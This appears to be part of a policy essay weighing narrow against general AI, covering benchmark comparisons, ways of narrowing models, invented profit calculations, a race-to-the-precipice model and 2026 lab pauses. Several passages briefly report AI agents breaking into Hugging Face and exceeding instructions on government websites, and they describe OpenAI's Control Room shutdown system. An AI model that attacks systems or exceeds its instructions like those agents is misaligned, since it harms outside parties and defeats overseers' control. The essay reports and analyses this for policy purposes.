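| Predicting a whole protein structure | Yes | Little | Specialists |
| Designing a protein to a written brief | Partly, since the real test is in a laboratory | Some | Contested |
| Contest programming | Yes | A lot | General models, in OpenAI's 2025 comparison |
| Olympiad mathematics | Yes, when proofs are formal | A lot | Both have reached gold level |
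| Finding an "interesting" enzyme | No | A lot | General agents, with specialised databases |

This pattern rests on a handful of cases, and most of the comparisons come from companies describing their own products. *The Shape of Math To Come* offers a competing explanation, the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson," which holds that general methods using ever more computing keep overtaking solutions experts design for one field. The record in programming fits this explanation well. OpenAI's protein results may be an early sign of the same thing in biology, but six years after AlphaFold 2's first success, general models still haven't overtaken specialized ones at predicting protein structure.

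Sutton's lesson is also about general methods, which needn't produce general systems. A developer could apply the same simple training method and a huge amount of computing to one subject. The essay *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* bets that with equal data and computing, 1,000 different narrow networks would beat a single AGI at any real business or military objective. It gives no measurements, and none of the contests above tests the bet, because the general models usually had more computing behind them. The essay also leaves out how developers budget. One training run for a general model can serve programmers, lawyers and biologists, while each narrow model needs its own budget.

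### Driving

Driving is harder to classify because it is one task that can involve almost anything. Michaud and colleagues say specialized systems do well at it, since a self-driving car doesn't have to learn from a broad collection of text. Aguirre thinks a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable enough.

They could both be right about different parts of driving. Most driving is repetitive, and a company with many cars can record a great deal of it. A child running after a ball is unusual for one driver but may appear often in a whole fleet's records. Other situations are too rare or odd to appear often even there, such as a police officer waving traffic the wrong way down a one-way street, or a hand-painted sign saying that the next bridge is out. Human drivers handle these by using things they learned elsewhere, such as how to read and what police officers are for.

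The remote staff who occasionally help Waymo's cars in effect supply the broad knowledge that the software lacks, so the software can stay narrow. This works because strange situations are uncommon enough for a small staff to handle, and a car can usually slow down or stop while it waits for advice. *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* claims that driverless vehicles are already safer than the average human without anything like an AGI, but any such safety record is partly due to the remote staff. A narrow system that has to act within seconds and can't safely stop, such as one landing a damaged aircraft, would need to have more of that broad knowledge itself.

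A developer could also put a broad language model in the car to interpret signs and gestures. Like Drexler's translator, the car would then have wide knowledge but a single job. It would lose one of AlphaFold's protections, because the model would know about people, but it could still only drive.

### Narrowing a broad model

Developers may be able to combine strong performance with narrowness by training a model broadly and then selling or using only a narrow product. The obvious method, fine-tuning a general model on one subject, doesn't really make it narrow. Calpha's score on general-knowledge questions fell by seven percentage points, enough for users to notice, but it still answers 70% of them correctly, so it remains a broad model.

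Pruning removes more, but it may not remove the dangerous parts. Michaud and colleagues didn't test what their Python models could still do outside Python. In their artificial networks, a skill that seemed to be gone sometimes came back after a little retraining, unless they had applied the penalty first. Anyone relying on pruning for safety would have to test it by trying to restore the deleted skills, as an attacker would.

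Distillation can exclude unwanted knowledge more thoroughly than pruning, because a small model that is trained from scratch to copy a large one only on Python has no leftover knowledge of chemistry to recover. But it needs more data than pruning does, so a developer might have to choose between using less data and leaving no unwanted knowledge in the model. Bengio and colleagues had this use of distillation in mind when they suggested making narrow agents from a general model.

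A developer can also filter dangerous material out of the training data. The model would then keep most of its breadth while lacking the dangerous capabilities. Outsiders partly restored such capabilities in Evo 2 with further training, so filtering gives the most protection when the developer keeps the weights private.

The experiment with the 68 bits suggests another limit of filtering. A network that had learned the four small groups had already learned most of what it needed for the 16-bit answer. Similarly, Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability apparently came from general skills such as coding. Removing every text about hacking wouldn't remove those skills, and a model without them would be useless to a programmer. Filtering should work better for knowledge that a model can't easily reconstruct from harmless information, such as the genome of a particular virus.

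Pruning and distillation also require someone to build the broad model first. A company could then release only specialized models to the public while its own researchers used the general model they were derived from. That would reduce misuse by customers but do much less to prevent loss of control, since most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release.

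## Does the market reward generality?

A company that has paid for a general model gives up a lot of sales if it keeps the model in-house and releases only narrow ones. It could sell the same model to a law firm, a hospital and a games studio without training anything new for them. Economists use the term economies of scope for cases like this, where one product with many uses costs less than a separate product for each. These savings can make a general model more profitable even if a specialized model would do better at every task.

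### One training run and many markets

The following figures are invented. A specialist model costs $60 million to build and earns $100 million in its domain, which might be contract law or reading X-rays. A general model costs $1.2 billion. Because it is slightly worse than the specialist everywhere, it earns only $85 million in each domain. In millions of dollars, a company serving n domains makes:

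- 40n with specialists, since each earns 100 and costs 60
- 85n − 1,200 with a general model

The two are equal when 45n = 1,200, or n ≈ 26.7, so the general model makes more money from the 27th domain onwards.

| Domains served | Profit from specialists | Profit from the general model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $400m | Loss of $350m |
| 20 | $800m | $500m |
| 27 | $1,080m | $1,095m |
| 40 | $1,600m | $2,200m |

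With 40 domains, the company makes $600 million more from a general model than from specialists, even though every customer gets a slightly worse product. Building 40 specialists would cost $2.4 billion, twice as much as the general model. But the general model needs 15 domains to recover its cost, so a company has to expect a wide market before building it and has a strong reason to keep looking for new uses afterwards.

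The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. If customers care more about quality and the general model earns only $60 million per domain, it doesn't match the specialists until the 60th domain, and at $40 million it never does. If a specialist costs $30 million instead of $60 million, perhaps because its developer adapts an open model that someone else trained, the break-even point rises from 27 domains to 80. Forty specialists would then make $2.8 billion, well above what the general model would make, though someone would still have had to pay for the open model.

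The choice is also different for a small company that wants to enter a single market, because it can make its $40 million without raising $1.2 billion. The example assumes that one developer could afford either plan, but only a few could. It also leaves out the cost of running the models and any harm to people who aren't customers.

A single general product is also easier to sell. A hospital that buys a general assistant can use it for letters, rotas and staff training under one contract, after one security review. With ten specialist products, it would need ten contracts and ten security reviews, and its staff would have to learn which one to use for each task.

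### The whole wage bill

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, gives a reason to think that AI has a very large number of domains to serve. Erdil and Barnett, who also argues for faster AI development, dispute the idea that AI will benefit the economy mainly by speeding up research and development (R&D). They find this idea in the writings and interviews of Amodei, Hassabis and, more moderately, Altman.

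Output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Research funded by private companies contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that. Erdil and Barnett estimate that publicly funded research, which has a much smaller budget but wider benefits, contributed about as much again. Research as a whole would then account for roughly 20% of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest came from things like better management and learning on the job.

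Erdil and Barnett also point out that the economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so an AI product that captured 1% of all spending on labour would earn twice as much as one that captured 10% of the spending on researchers. Companies also keep only part of the value of their research, because rivals copy it and customers benefit from it. They advise AI companies that, for the foreseeable future, agents that can browse the web, operate commercial software and do ordinary office work will be more profitable than brilliant assistants for biologists.

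They also doubt that AI could take over research before other work. They listed 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six of them, but for only one of the five most important. The other four involve work such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. An AI system able to do all of that could do most other jobs too, and those jobs would bring in more money. The ratings are their own guesses, but the point fits Amodei's "virtual biologist", who also has to do far more than reason.

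Some economists credit research with much more of past growth. Erdil and Barnett answer that even in a model that attributes all efficiency gains to research, a 1% rise in research spending increases output by about 0.3%, while a 1% rise in labour increases it by about 0.6%. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends their post and calls the claim "big-if-true" before criticising it.

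The argument has two limits here. First, money earned is a poor measure of what people gain, since a cure for cancer would be worth far more to patients than its inventor could charge. Second, a broad market doesn't by itself require a broad model. The wage bill covers thousands of occupations, and separate machines have been taking over parts of it since the first power looms. Erdil and Barnett show that n is large in the example above, but concluding that one model should serve all n domains also requires economies of scope.

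### The phone and the torch

Carlsmith considers specialisation as a safety measure, because an AI system that is brilliant at one kind of science but poor at hacking, persuasion and military strategy would be much less dangerous than a general one and about as useful for curing cancer. He then asks whether the economy would favour such systems, and finds reasons on both sides.

In favour of specialists, he notes that developers can tune them more heavily for a single job. The torch, camera and speakers in an iPhone are all worse than the best standalone versions. Human economies also rely on the division of labour, and developers will probably be able to shape an AI system for one task more freely than employers can shape a person.

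But nearly everyone carries a phone instead of a set of specialized devices. Separate devices cost more to make and take up more room than one, and much the same may be true of AI models. Specialized systems are also harder to adapt. For example, a factory may have to buy new robots when it changes its product. Coordinating them is harder too, since someone with separate assistants for email, scheduling, travel and research has to pass information between them, which is part of the work the assistants were meant to remove.

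Carlsmith observes that employers prize people with broad skills, such as chief executives and generals, but cautions against inferring too much from this. Farmers have broad skills too, and automated agriculture doesn't require a robot farmer. A job may be broad only because hiring a separate person for each part would be impractical, which is less of a problem with software.

How developers train models may matter more than what customers want. GPT-3 learned to predict many kinds of text before OpenAI fine-tuned it for coding. For a task like designing a good railway system, there may be too few examples to train a specialized model directly, so it may be more practical to build a model that already knows a great deal and can learn new tasks quickly.

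A market could reward generality even if no customer wanted it. Under Carlsmith's definition of an incentive, if people want tables and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even though every buyer would prefer a fireproof one. Similarly, a law firm that buys a model for drafting contracts doesn't care whether it can also write recipes, but the best model available for contracts can do both because it was trained on text about all kinds of subjects.

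He gives an 80% chance that there will be strong incentives to build the class of systems he considers dangerous, assuming that they become feasible and affordable by 2070. This estimate is easy to misuse in this debate because it concerns systems that plan and understand power, and does not directly measure how many kinds of task they can do. His 20% of doubt comes partly from the possibility that collections of highly specialised systems will do most of the work. He also expects systems outside the dangerous class to play a key part in the economy whatever happens.

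### Why buyers might prefer agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, makes the best-known case that the market will move from tools to agents. The essay gives an economic argument and a technical one.

The economic argument depends on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. When engineers speed up one step of a process, the steps they haven't improved take up a larger share of the total time. If a person who approves trades accounts for half of the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast program can at most double the system's speed. As the program gets faster, the person accounts for more of the remaining delay, so the firm gains more by removing them. The firm may eventually replace the person with a program that is worse in several respects, just because the program is faster.

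People may also stop adding much. In "advanced chess", a human and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the humans mostly chose among moves the program suggested. By around 2007, according to Gwern, teams were increasingly winning because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

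On this view, customers accept advice but prefer results. A driver who asks Google Maps for a route would rather already be at the destination, and an investor would rather have the profit than a good tip about a stock that will move in a few microseconds.

The technical argument is that agency makes a system better at thinking as well as at acting. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to work on a problem or when to consult a database will learn more from the same resources. Similarly, a medical trial whose organisers can stop once the answer is clear may need only a fraction of the patients that a fixed-length trial needs. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose just to answer. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also compares only performance,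 and a buyer has to consider what happens when the agent acts wrongly.

Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to remain. The forecast has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that AI companies are now trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

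All of this concerns autonomy, though, which doesn't require generality. High-frequency trading programs and self-driving cars are autonomous but very narrow, so narrow agents could satisfy buyers if they only wanted agents.

Broader agents are more useful in jobs that mix different tasks. A clerk who processes invoices also phones suppliers, reads handwritten notes and notices when an address looks wrong. An agent trained only on invoices would have to stop and get a person to do the rest. If those interruptions took up a tenth of the original working time, Amdahl's law would limit the whole process to ten times its old speed, however good the agent became at invoices. A broader agent would stop less often. This seems to be the strongest link between what Gwern describes and demand for generality, though it is weaker for jobs that consist of one repeated task.

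### The case for small specialists

Running costs may favour specialised models, even if training costs don't. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues (2025) argue that companies waste money by using large general models for nearly everything their agents do. Their research site belongs to the chip-maker NVIDIA, but they state in a footnote that the views are their own.

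They define a small language model as one that can run on an ordinary consumer device fast enough for a single user. In 2025 that meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Their main observation is that an agent uses only a tiny part of what a large model can do. When an agent books a flight, for example, most of its requests to the model are for tasks such as turning a sentence into a correctly formatted command. Developers write long instructions to restrict a large model to this narrow job. A small model trained for the job could do it more cheaply and would be less likely to answer in a format that crashes the software.

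Belcak and colleagues estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion. Fine-tuning the smaller model takes a few hours on a graphics chip, so a developer can add a new behaviour overnight. Some small models also outperform large ones at particular jobs. Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling software tools.

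They also describe how a company could make the change gradually. It would begin with a large general model and record every request and answer. Once it had enough examples of some routine request, it would use them to train a small specialist model, which would then handle requests of that kind. The large model would still handle conversations and anything unusual.

The savings could be very large. In another invented example, an agent makes 1,000 requests to a large model at one cent each, so a job costs $10. Its developer moves 900 routine requests to small models that cost a twentieth as much. The job now costs $1.45, and the seller of the large model receives $1 instead of $10. Unless cheaper agents lead people to run many more jobs, that is a serious loss for a company that sells only general models. Yet the large model still accounts for 69% of the customer's spending, because each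 hard request costs 20 times as much as a routine one. That share would be 53% if the small models were 10 times cheaper than the large one, and 77% if they were 30 times cheaper.

So specialists could take over most requests while general models kept most of the revenue. Customers would also still need the general model, because it selects the next step and handles whatever the specialists can't.

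Belcak and colleagues consider the objection that a larger model of the same generation will always understand language better, even on a narrow task. They think large models are dominant partly because of habit and money already spent. They cite an estimate that companies have invested $57 billion in the cloud infrastructure that serves general models, and expected to earn it back within three or four years. Companies that made this investment have good reason to keep sending requests to their data centres. If so, the industry favours general models partly because of its past choices, whether or not those models serve customers better.

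A small model can still be general, however. Many of the small models in the paper can hold a conversation and write code, and the paper praises their common-sense reasoning. Some, such as the small versions of DeepSeek-R1, also depend on a larger model for their training. The paper is therefore good evidence that a company can save money by not using its biggest model for everything, but weaker evidence that an industry of narrow developers could manage without anyone building large models.

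### What narrow systems have earned

OpenAI and Anthropic have built very large businesses by selling access to general models. Isomorphic Labs, which develops drugs with successors to AlphaFold, was still in preclinical trials in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Preclinical trials come before any test in people, so the company had no medicine of its own to sell.

The two businesses earn money on different schedules, which makes that apparent win for generality less clear. A company can start charging for a chatbot on the day it releases it, while a drug developer may wait a decade and then earn billions from a single product. Sales also don't guarantee profits, because training the leading general models is extraordinarily expensive. The income of OpenAI and Anthropic proves that customers want general models, but not yet that investors will earn back what they have put in.

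AlphaFold has earned much less than it could have, because DeepMind gave its predictions away. In a conversation at Stanford (McDowell, 2026), Hassabis said the 200 million structures "would have been hugely valuable to keep proprietary", and that finding them by experiment would have cost an incalculable sum. But he said one company could have explored only a small part of what they made possible, whereas about three million researchers now use them. DeepMind had also trained the system on public data. AlphaFold's small revenue therefore doesn't show that nobody would pay for a narrow system. It better illustrates Erdil and Barnett's point that the benefits of research mostly go to people other than the company that did it.

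In 2023, Meta closed the team behind the ESM-2 protein models as it moved towards commercial uses of AI. The team's work was scientifically valuable but had no obvious connection to Meta's products. Meta was also cutting thousands of jobs that year, so the closure alone doesn't show that the company considered narrow models a bad investment. It does suggest that scientific value did little to protect the team when Meta was cutting costs.

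Meta's main business suggests that the market also rewards narrow AI. Most of its revenue comes from advertising, as does most of Google's, and that income depends heavily on systems that only decide which post, video or advert to show next. For years, these may well have been the most profitable AI systems in the world. Gwern mentions that YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning to choose it, which made the system more agentic without changing its job.

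Recommendation systems succeed because their task is valuable enough on its own to justify building the best possible specialist. The task earns tens of billions of dollars, compared with $100 million in the invented example. These systems also have advantages that have little to do with AI, such as billions of existing users. Both companies now spend much of the profit from these narrow systems on general models.

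Passengers pay for Waymo's rides, so there is clearly a market for a narrow agent, but it is unclear whether the service is profitable. Its parent company, Alphabet, doesn't publish Waymo's profits separately, and developing the service took well over a decade of heavy spending. Driving may be another domain big enough to support its own specialized system. There are probably a few dozen such domains, and a very large number that are too small for anyone to spend billions of dollars on a dedicated system.

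### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Microsoft has come closer than any other large company to promising specialised AI as a policy. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, set out a plan for "humanist superintelligence", meaning systems that would work on particular problems, tend towards a single domain and stay within limits, rather than an unbounded, highly autonomous intelligence. Medicine would be one of the first fields. An expert system for diagnosis could save many lives without being able to do anything else, so the plan has much in common with what Aguirre and Yampolskiy want.

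Three months later, in February 2026, Suleyman forecast that within 12 to 18 months AI would fully automate most of the tasks that white-collar workers do at a computer. He gave lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff as examples.

The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because a forecast about the whole industry isn't a plan for one company, and Microsoft could in principle build a separate system for each profession. But that would be an odd approach, since project managers spend much of their time dealing with lawyers, accountants and marketing staff, and a system that did their job would need to understand much of those other jobs too. The market Suleyman described in February is the wage bill that Erdil and Barnett discuss, where a general model has its greatest commercial advantage.

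Microsoft's products so far reflect the forecast more than the promise. Its main AI product is Copilot, an assistant based on general language models that it sells to users of Word, Excel, Outlook and many other products. By the end of 2025, the models it had built in-house included a general text model as well as two fairly narrow ones, for speech and images. Its best-known medical project, a research system for diagnosing difficult cases, is a specialised product, but it uses general language models to play the parts of a panel of doctors.

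The promise may still have been sincere. A company can reasonably build a medical system from general parts while limiting what it is allowed to do, and people worried about loss of control might welcome those limits. But the company with the most explicit public commitment to domain-specific AI still earns its money from a product marketed as helping with everything.

### Profit or founding belief

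Some developers wanted to build AGI long before there was any money in it, so a change in costs or prices may be less likely to make them build something else than if profit were their only motive.

When Hassabis and his co-founders sought investors in 2010, DeepMind's mission of solving intelligence and then everything else was already their business plan. He told the Stanford audience that investors were confused, but "we really meant it". By solving intelligence, he said, they meant building AGI. DeepMind had a couple of million dollars, and the founders took no salary. For months its first major system couldn't win a single point at Pong, and Hassabis began to wonder whether they had started 10 or 20 years too early. He said that if the company had failed, he would have continued the work some other way, perhaps at a university. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the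 Military* describes creating AGI as his life's goal.

General AI made no profits in 2010, so profits can't explain those choices. DeepMind's narrow successes were also steps in a programme to build general AI. Hassabis chose games because they had clear scores and were safe to practise on, and he hoped the methods would carry over to other problems. He started AlphaFold as soon as his team got back from AlphaGo's match in Seoul. On this account, AlphaFold, a famous narrow system, exists because DeepMind was trying to build a general one.

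Founders who want AGI also need investors or a parent company to pay for computing power, and those backers need customers. TIME points out that AGI will need an amount of computing power that only a few technology giants have, which gives Google more leverage over Hassabis than he might like to admit. When DeepMind joined Google, he obtained a pledge that its AI would never be used for military purposes. Ten years later, the pledge was gone and Google was selling AI services to armed forces. Even if belief decides what a laboratory ultimately hopes to build, revenue determines which laboratories can afford to try and what they release along the way.

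In an interview with the Guardian, Hassabis regretted how quickly AI had left the laboratory. If he had had his way, he said, it would have stayed "in the lab for longer" while he and his colleagues did more work like AlphaFold and perhaps cured cancer. *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'* (Crouse, 2025) reported the interview on 5 August 2025, and Fanatical Futurist's *Hassabis thinks the AI revolution will be 10x bigger and faster* (2025) reproduces the fullest wording.

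People who favour narrow AI can fairly quote this remark, since the head of a leading laboratory is saying he would have preferred more AlphaFolds and fewer early products. But he was talking about the order and speed of development. He has wanted to build AGI for more than 30 years, and nothing in the remark suggests he would have stopped at narrow tools. The remark is evidence that commercial pressure brought general systems to the public sooner than he wanted, but it doesn't show that this pressure is why DeepMind is building them.

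Companies without such a history are a better test of the profit motive. Microsoft and Meta were established businesses with other products, and both turned to general models on a large scale after ChatGPT showed that people would use them. Meta laid off its protein team in the same period. Profit and the fear of losing existing customers to someone else's assistant seem enough to explain the two companies' shift.

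That fear doesn't require general AI to be very profitable. A search company might expect to earn less from a chatbot than from its current adverts and still build one, because the adverts will be worth little if its users leave for a rival's chatbot. Hassabis summarized this reasoning when he told Fortune, "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will" (*How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma*, 2026).

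## Do competition and law lead developers to accept the added risk?

Fear of losing customers to a rival's assistant can explain why a company builds general AI even if it expects to earn less from it, but not why it would also accept a chance of catastrophe. Whether a company accepts that risk depends largely on who would bear the losses. Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people other than those who decided to incur it, and a company has little financial reason to avoid such costs.

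### Who pays for a disaster

In the invented example with 40 markets, a company made $0.6 billion more from a general model than from specialist models. Suppose the general model also adds a 0.1% chance of a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion, and that the company could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt.

| | For the company | For society as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Extra profit | $0.6bn | $0.6bn |
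| Loss if the disaster happens | $100bn | $10,000bn |
| Expected loss at 0.1% | $0.1bn | $10bn |
| Balance | Gain of $0.5bn | Loss of $9.4bn |

The company builds the model, and would do so at any chance of disaster below 0.6%, because a 0.6% chance of losing $100 billion cancels out the $0.6 billion profit. For society, the same profit justifies a chance of no more than 0.006%. If the chance is between those two figures, a company that counts only its own money will take a risk that costs everyone else more than the company earns.

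The sum leaves out what users gain. Law firms and hospitals that buy the model presumably get more out of it than they pay. If their gains came to more than $9.4 billion, the world would on average be better off with the model, and Barnett would expect the gains from general AI to be far larger. But nobody can measure the probability. At 0.5%, the company would still build the model, and users would have to gain $49.4 billion to make up for the risk. The gains might also go to different people from those who were hurt.

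The calculation also leaves out the fact that extinction would kill the company's directors. No court would be left to award damages, but a director who believed in the danger would still have a personal reason to stop, even if continuing looked profitable. That reason weakens if a rival is about to build a similar model, because stopping would then cost the company half a billion dollars and leave the director in almost as much danger as before.

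### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically what rivals would do in this position. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

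A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 2, the gap in skill between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

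Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. The simplest case is one in which the teams know nothing about anybody's capability, including their own. They all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. In the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/n, it now causes a disaster slightly more often, and this costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

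s = μ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams would both be completely safe, but five teams would each choose s = 0.4, and the winner would cause a disaster 60% of the time.

The paper also has formulas for teams that know more. For the same values of μ and e, they give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
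|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, adding teams makes the race more dangerous, and surprisingly, so does giving them more information. When every team knows who is ahead, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, the hostility between teams, up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a big lead can be careful, but one with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. Less hostility lowers the risk considerably. In the five-team race with no information, reducing e from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 60% to 20%.

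More teams can sometimes make the race safer. If skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With μ = 10 and e = 1, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%.

The model is too pessimistic because it treats every precaution as purely a disadvantage to developers. In *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader objects that developers need some safety just to make a system work in practice. A coding agent that attacks strangers' servers would be hard to sell. The reader also suggests adding a government regulator to the model. Real companies also release one model after another, so they can respond to what happens to rivals, whereas the teams in the paper make a single choice.

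The model doesn't represent breadth, but staying narrow would work like a very high safety level. A team that built only protein models would almost never lose control of one, but it would almost certainly lose a race to build general AI. Armstrong and colleagues recommend steering research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. Protein prediction may be one of them, since a developer can't get more accurate structures by skipping safety tests. Armstrong and colleagues also recommend that teams merge, which would leave fewer competitors, but OpenAI argues in *People must remain in control of the future* that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

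### How Anthropic and OpenAI behaved in 2026

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its safety commitments. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

This is close to what the race model predicts when everybody knows who is ahead, since the leader in that model also takes precautions in proportion to its lead. Anthropic's caution with Mythos fits too. According to the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months.

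In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, limits on the pace of progress agreed among companies in democratic countries, and talks with authoritarian governments. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Slowing down would depend on others, including the US government, which would have to grant an exemption from antitrust law's limits on agreements between competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the incentives but notes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to go public. He doesn't think the industry should police itself.

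OpenAI's behaviour is the main evidence against a simple race to the bottom. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused training of its most advanced models in the summer, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and moved resources to safety work. It paused training again in late September, after agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, the company expects to need more pauses.

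The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October, about a week after the September pause began, with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room that can stop any model in its research network within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the models are blocked until engineers restore it. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI says the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it doesn't know whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

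OpenAI also dropped a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, after the model did worse in safety tests. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) attributes this to the Wall Street Journal. Dropping the release seems better evidence of restraint than a week without training. But a model that doesn't stay within its instructions could also drive away customers and bring lawsuits, so the decision may have served OpenAI's own interests, as the LessWrong reader would expect.

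Employees have pushed in the same direction. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which Leo Gao of OpenAI signed, asks the industry to prepare for a possible slowdown, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. The request is modest and the letter isn't binding, but it shows that some of the people whose skills the companies compete for want more caution than the market has produced.

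### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller research projects continue, so the company will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

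Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial", since the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. It also reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. At least one rival therefore kept up its pace.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. The blogger also found the delay listed among the risks to investors in the prospectus Anthropic filed in October, next to a warning that safety measures could slow the company "relative to competitors". A false statement in a prospectus could have legal consequences, so the blogger accepts that some delay took place. The share price rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence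 of what investors thought of the delay.

Anthropic's waiting period also gives a rough idea of how much competition matters. The company now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable successors, though safety research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the gap to investors who want new models as soon as possible. That is plausible, and the race model predicts it, because a developer can be more cautious under a rule that also binds its rivals. But Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait, so 14 days could also be a first experiment.

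Dario Amodei has a more hopeful account of competition, which he calls the Race to the Top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down. Those companies then nearly always became more interested in the practice. If this works, safety helps a developer attract talent, which offsets part of the competitive disadvantage. OpenAI soon matched Anthropic's promise of access for evaluators. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead by example, which makes others race as well. He adds that the evaluators haven't received the full access that the companies promised.

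Events in 2026 support a limited version of the race argument. Developers gave up weeks of training, a planned product and part of a lead, so they don't accept every risk that competition would reward. But every measure affected only how quickly or how safely a company would produce its next general system. None of the developers offered to stop building general models or to build narrow ones instead, and Amodei still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

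### A limit the companies could share

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that developers agree not to go beyond a certain level of capability until they can monitor their models better. His main measure of capability is perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. Exame reports that Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones.

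OpenAI has promised to publish its figures. In the race model, publishing them would be dangerous because teams that know their rivals are close take fewer precautions. However, the teams in the model can't make agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach. Publishing figures makes sense if a binding limit follows, but otherwise it will only give the companies a better idea of how close the race is.

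So far there is no binding limit on how far AI can surpass people. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI, which proposed such a limit, hasn't said who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. Laboratories also test on different data, and later training can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity from the first stage of training.

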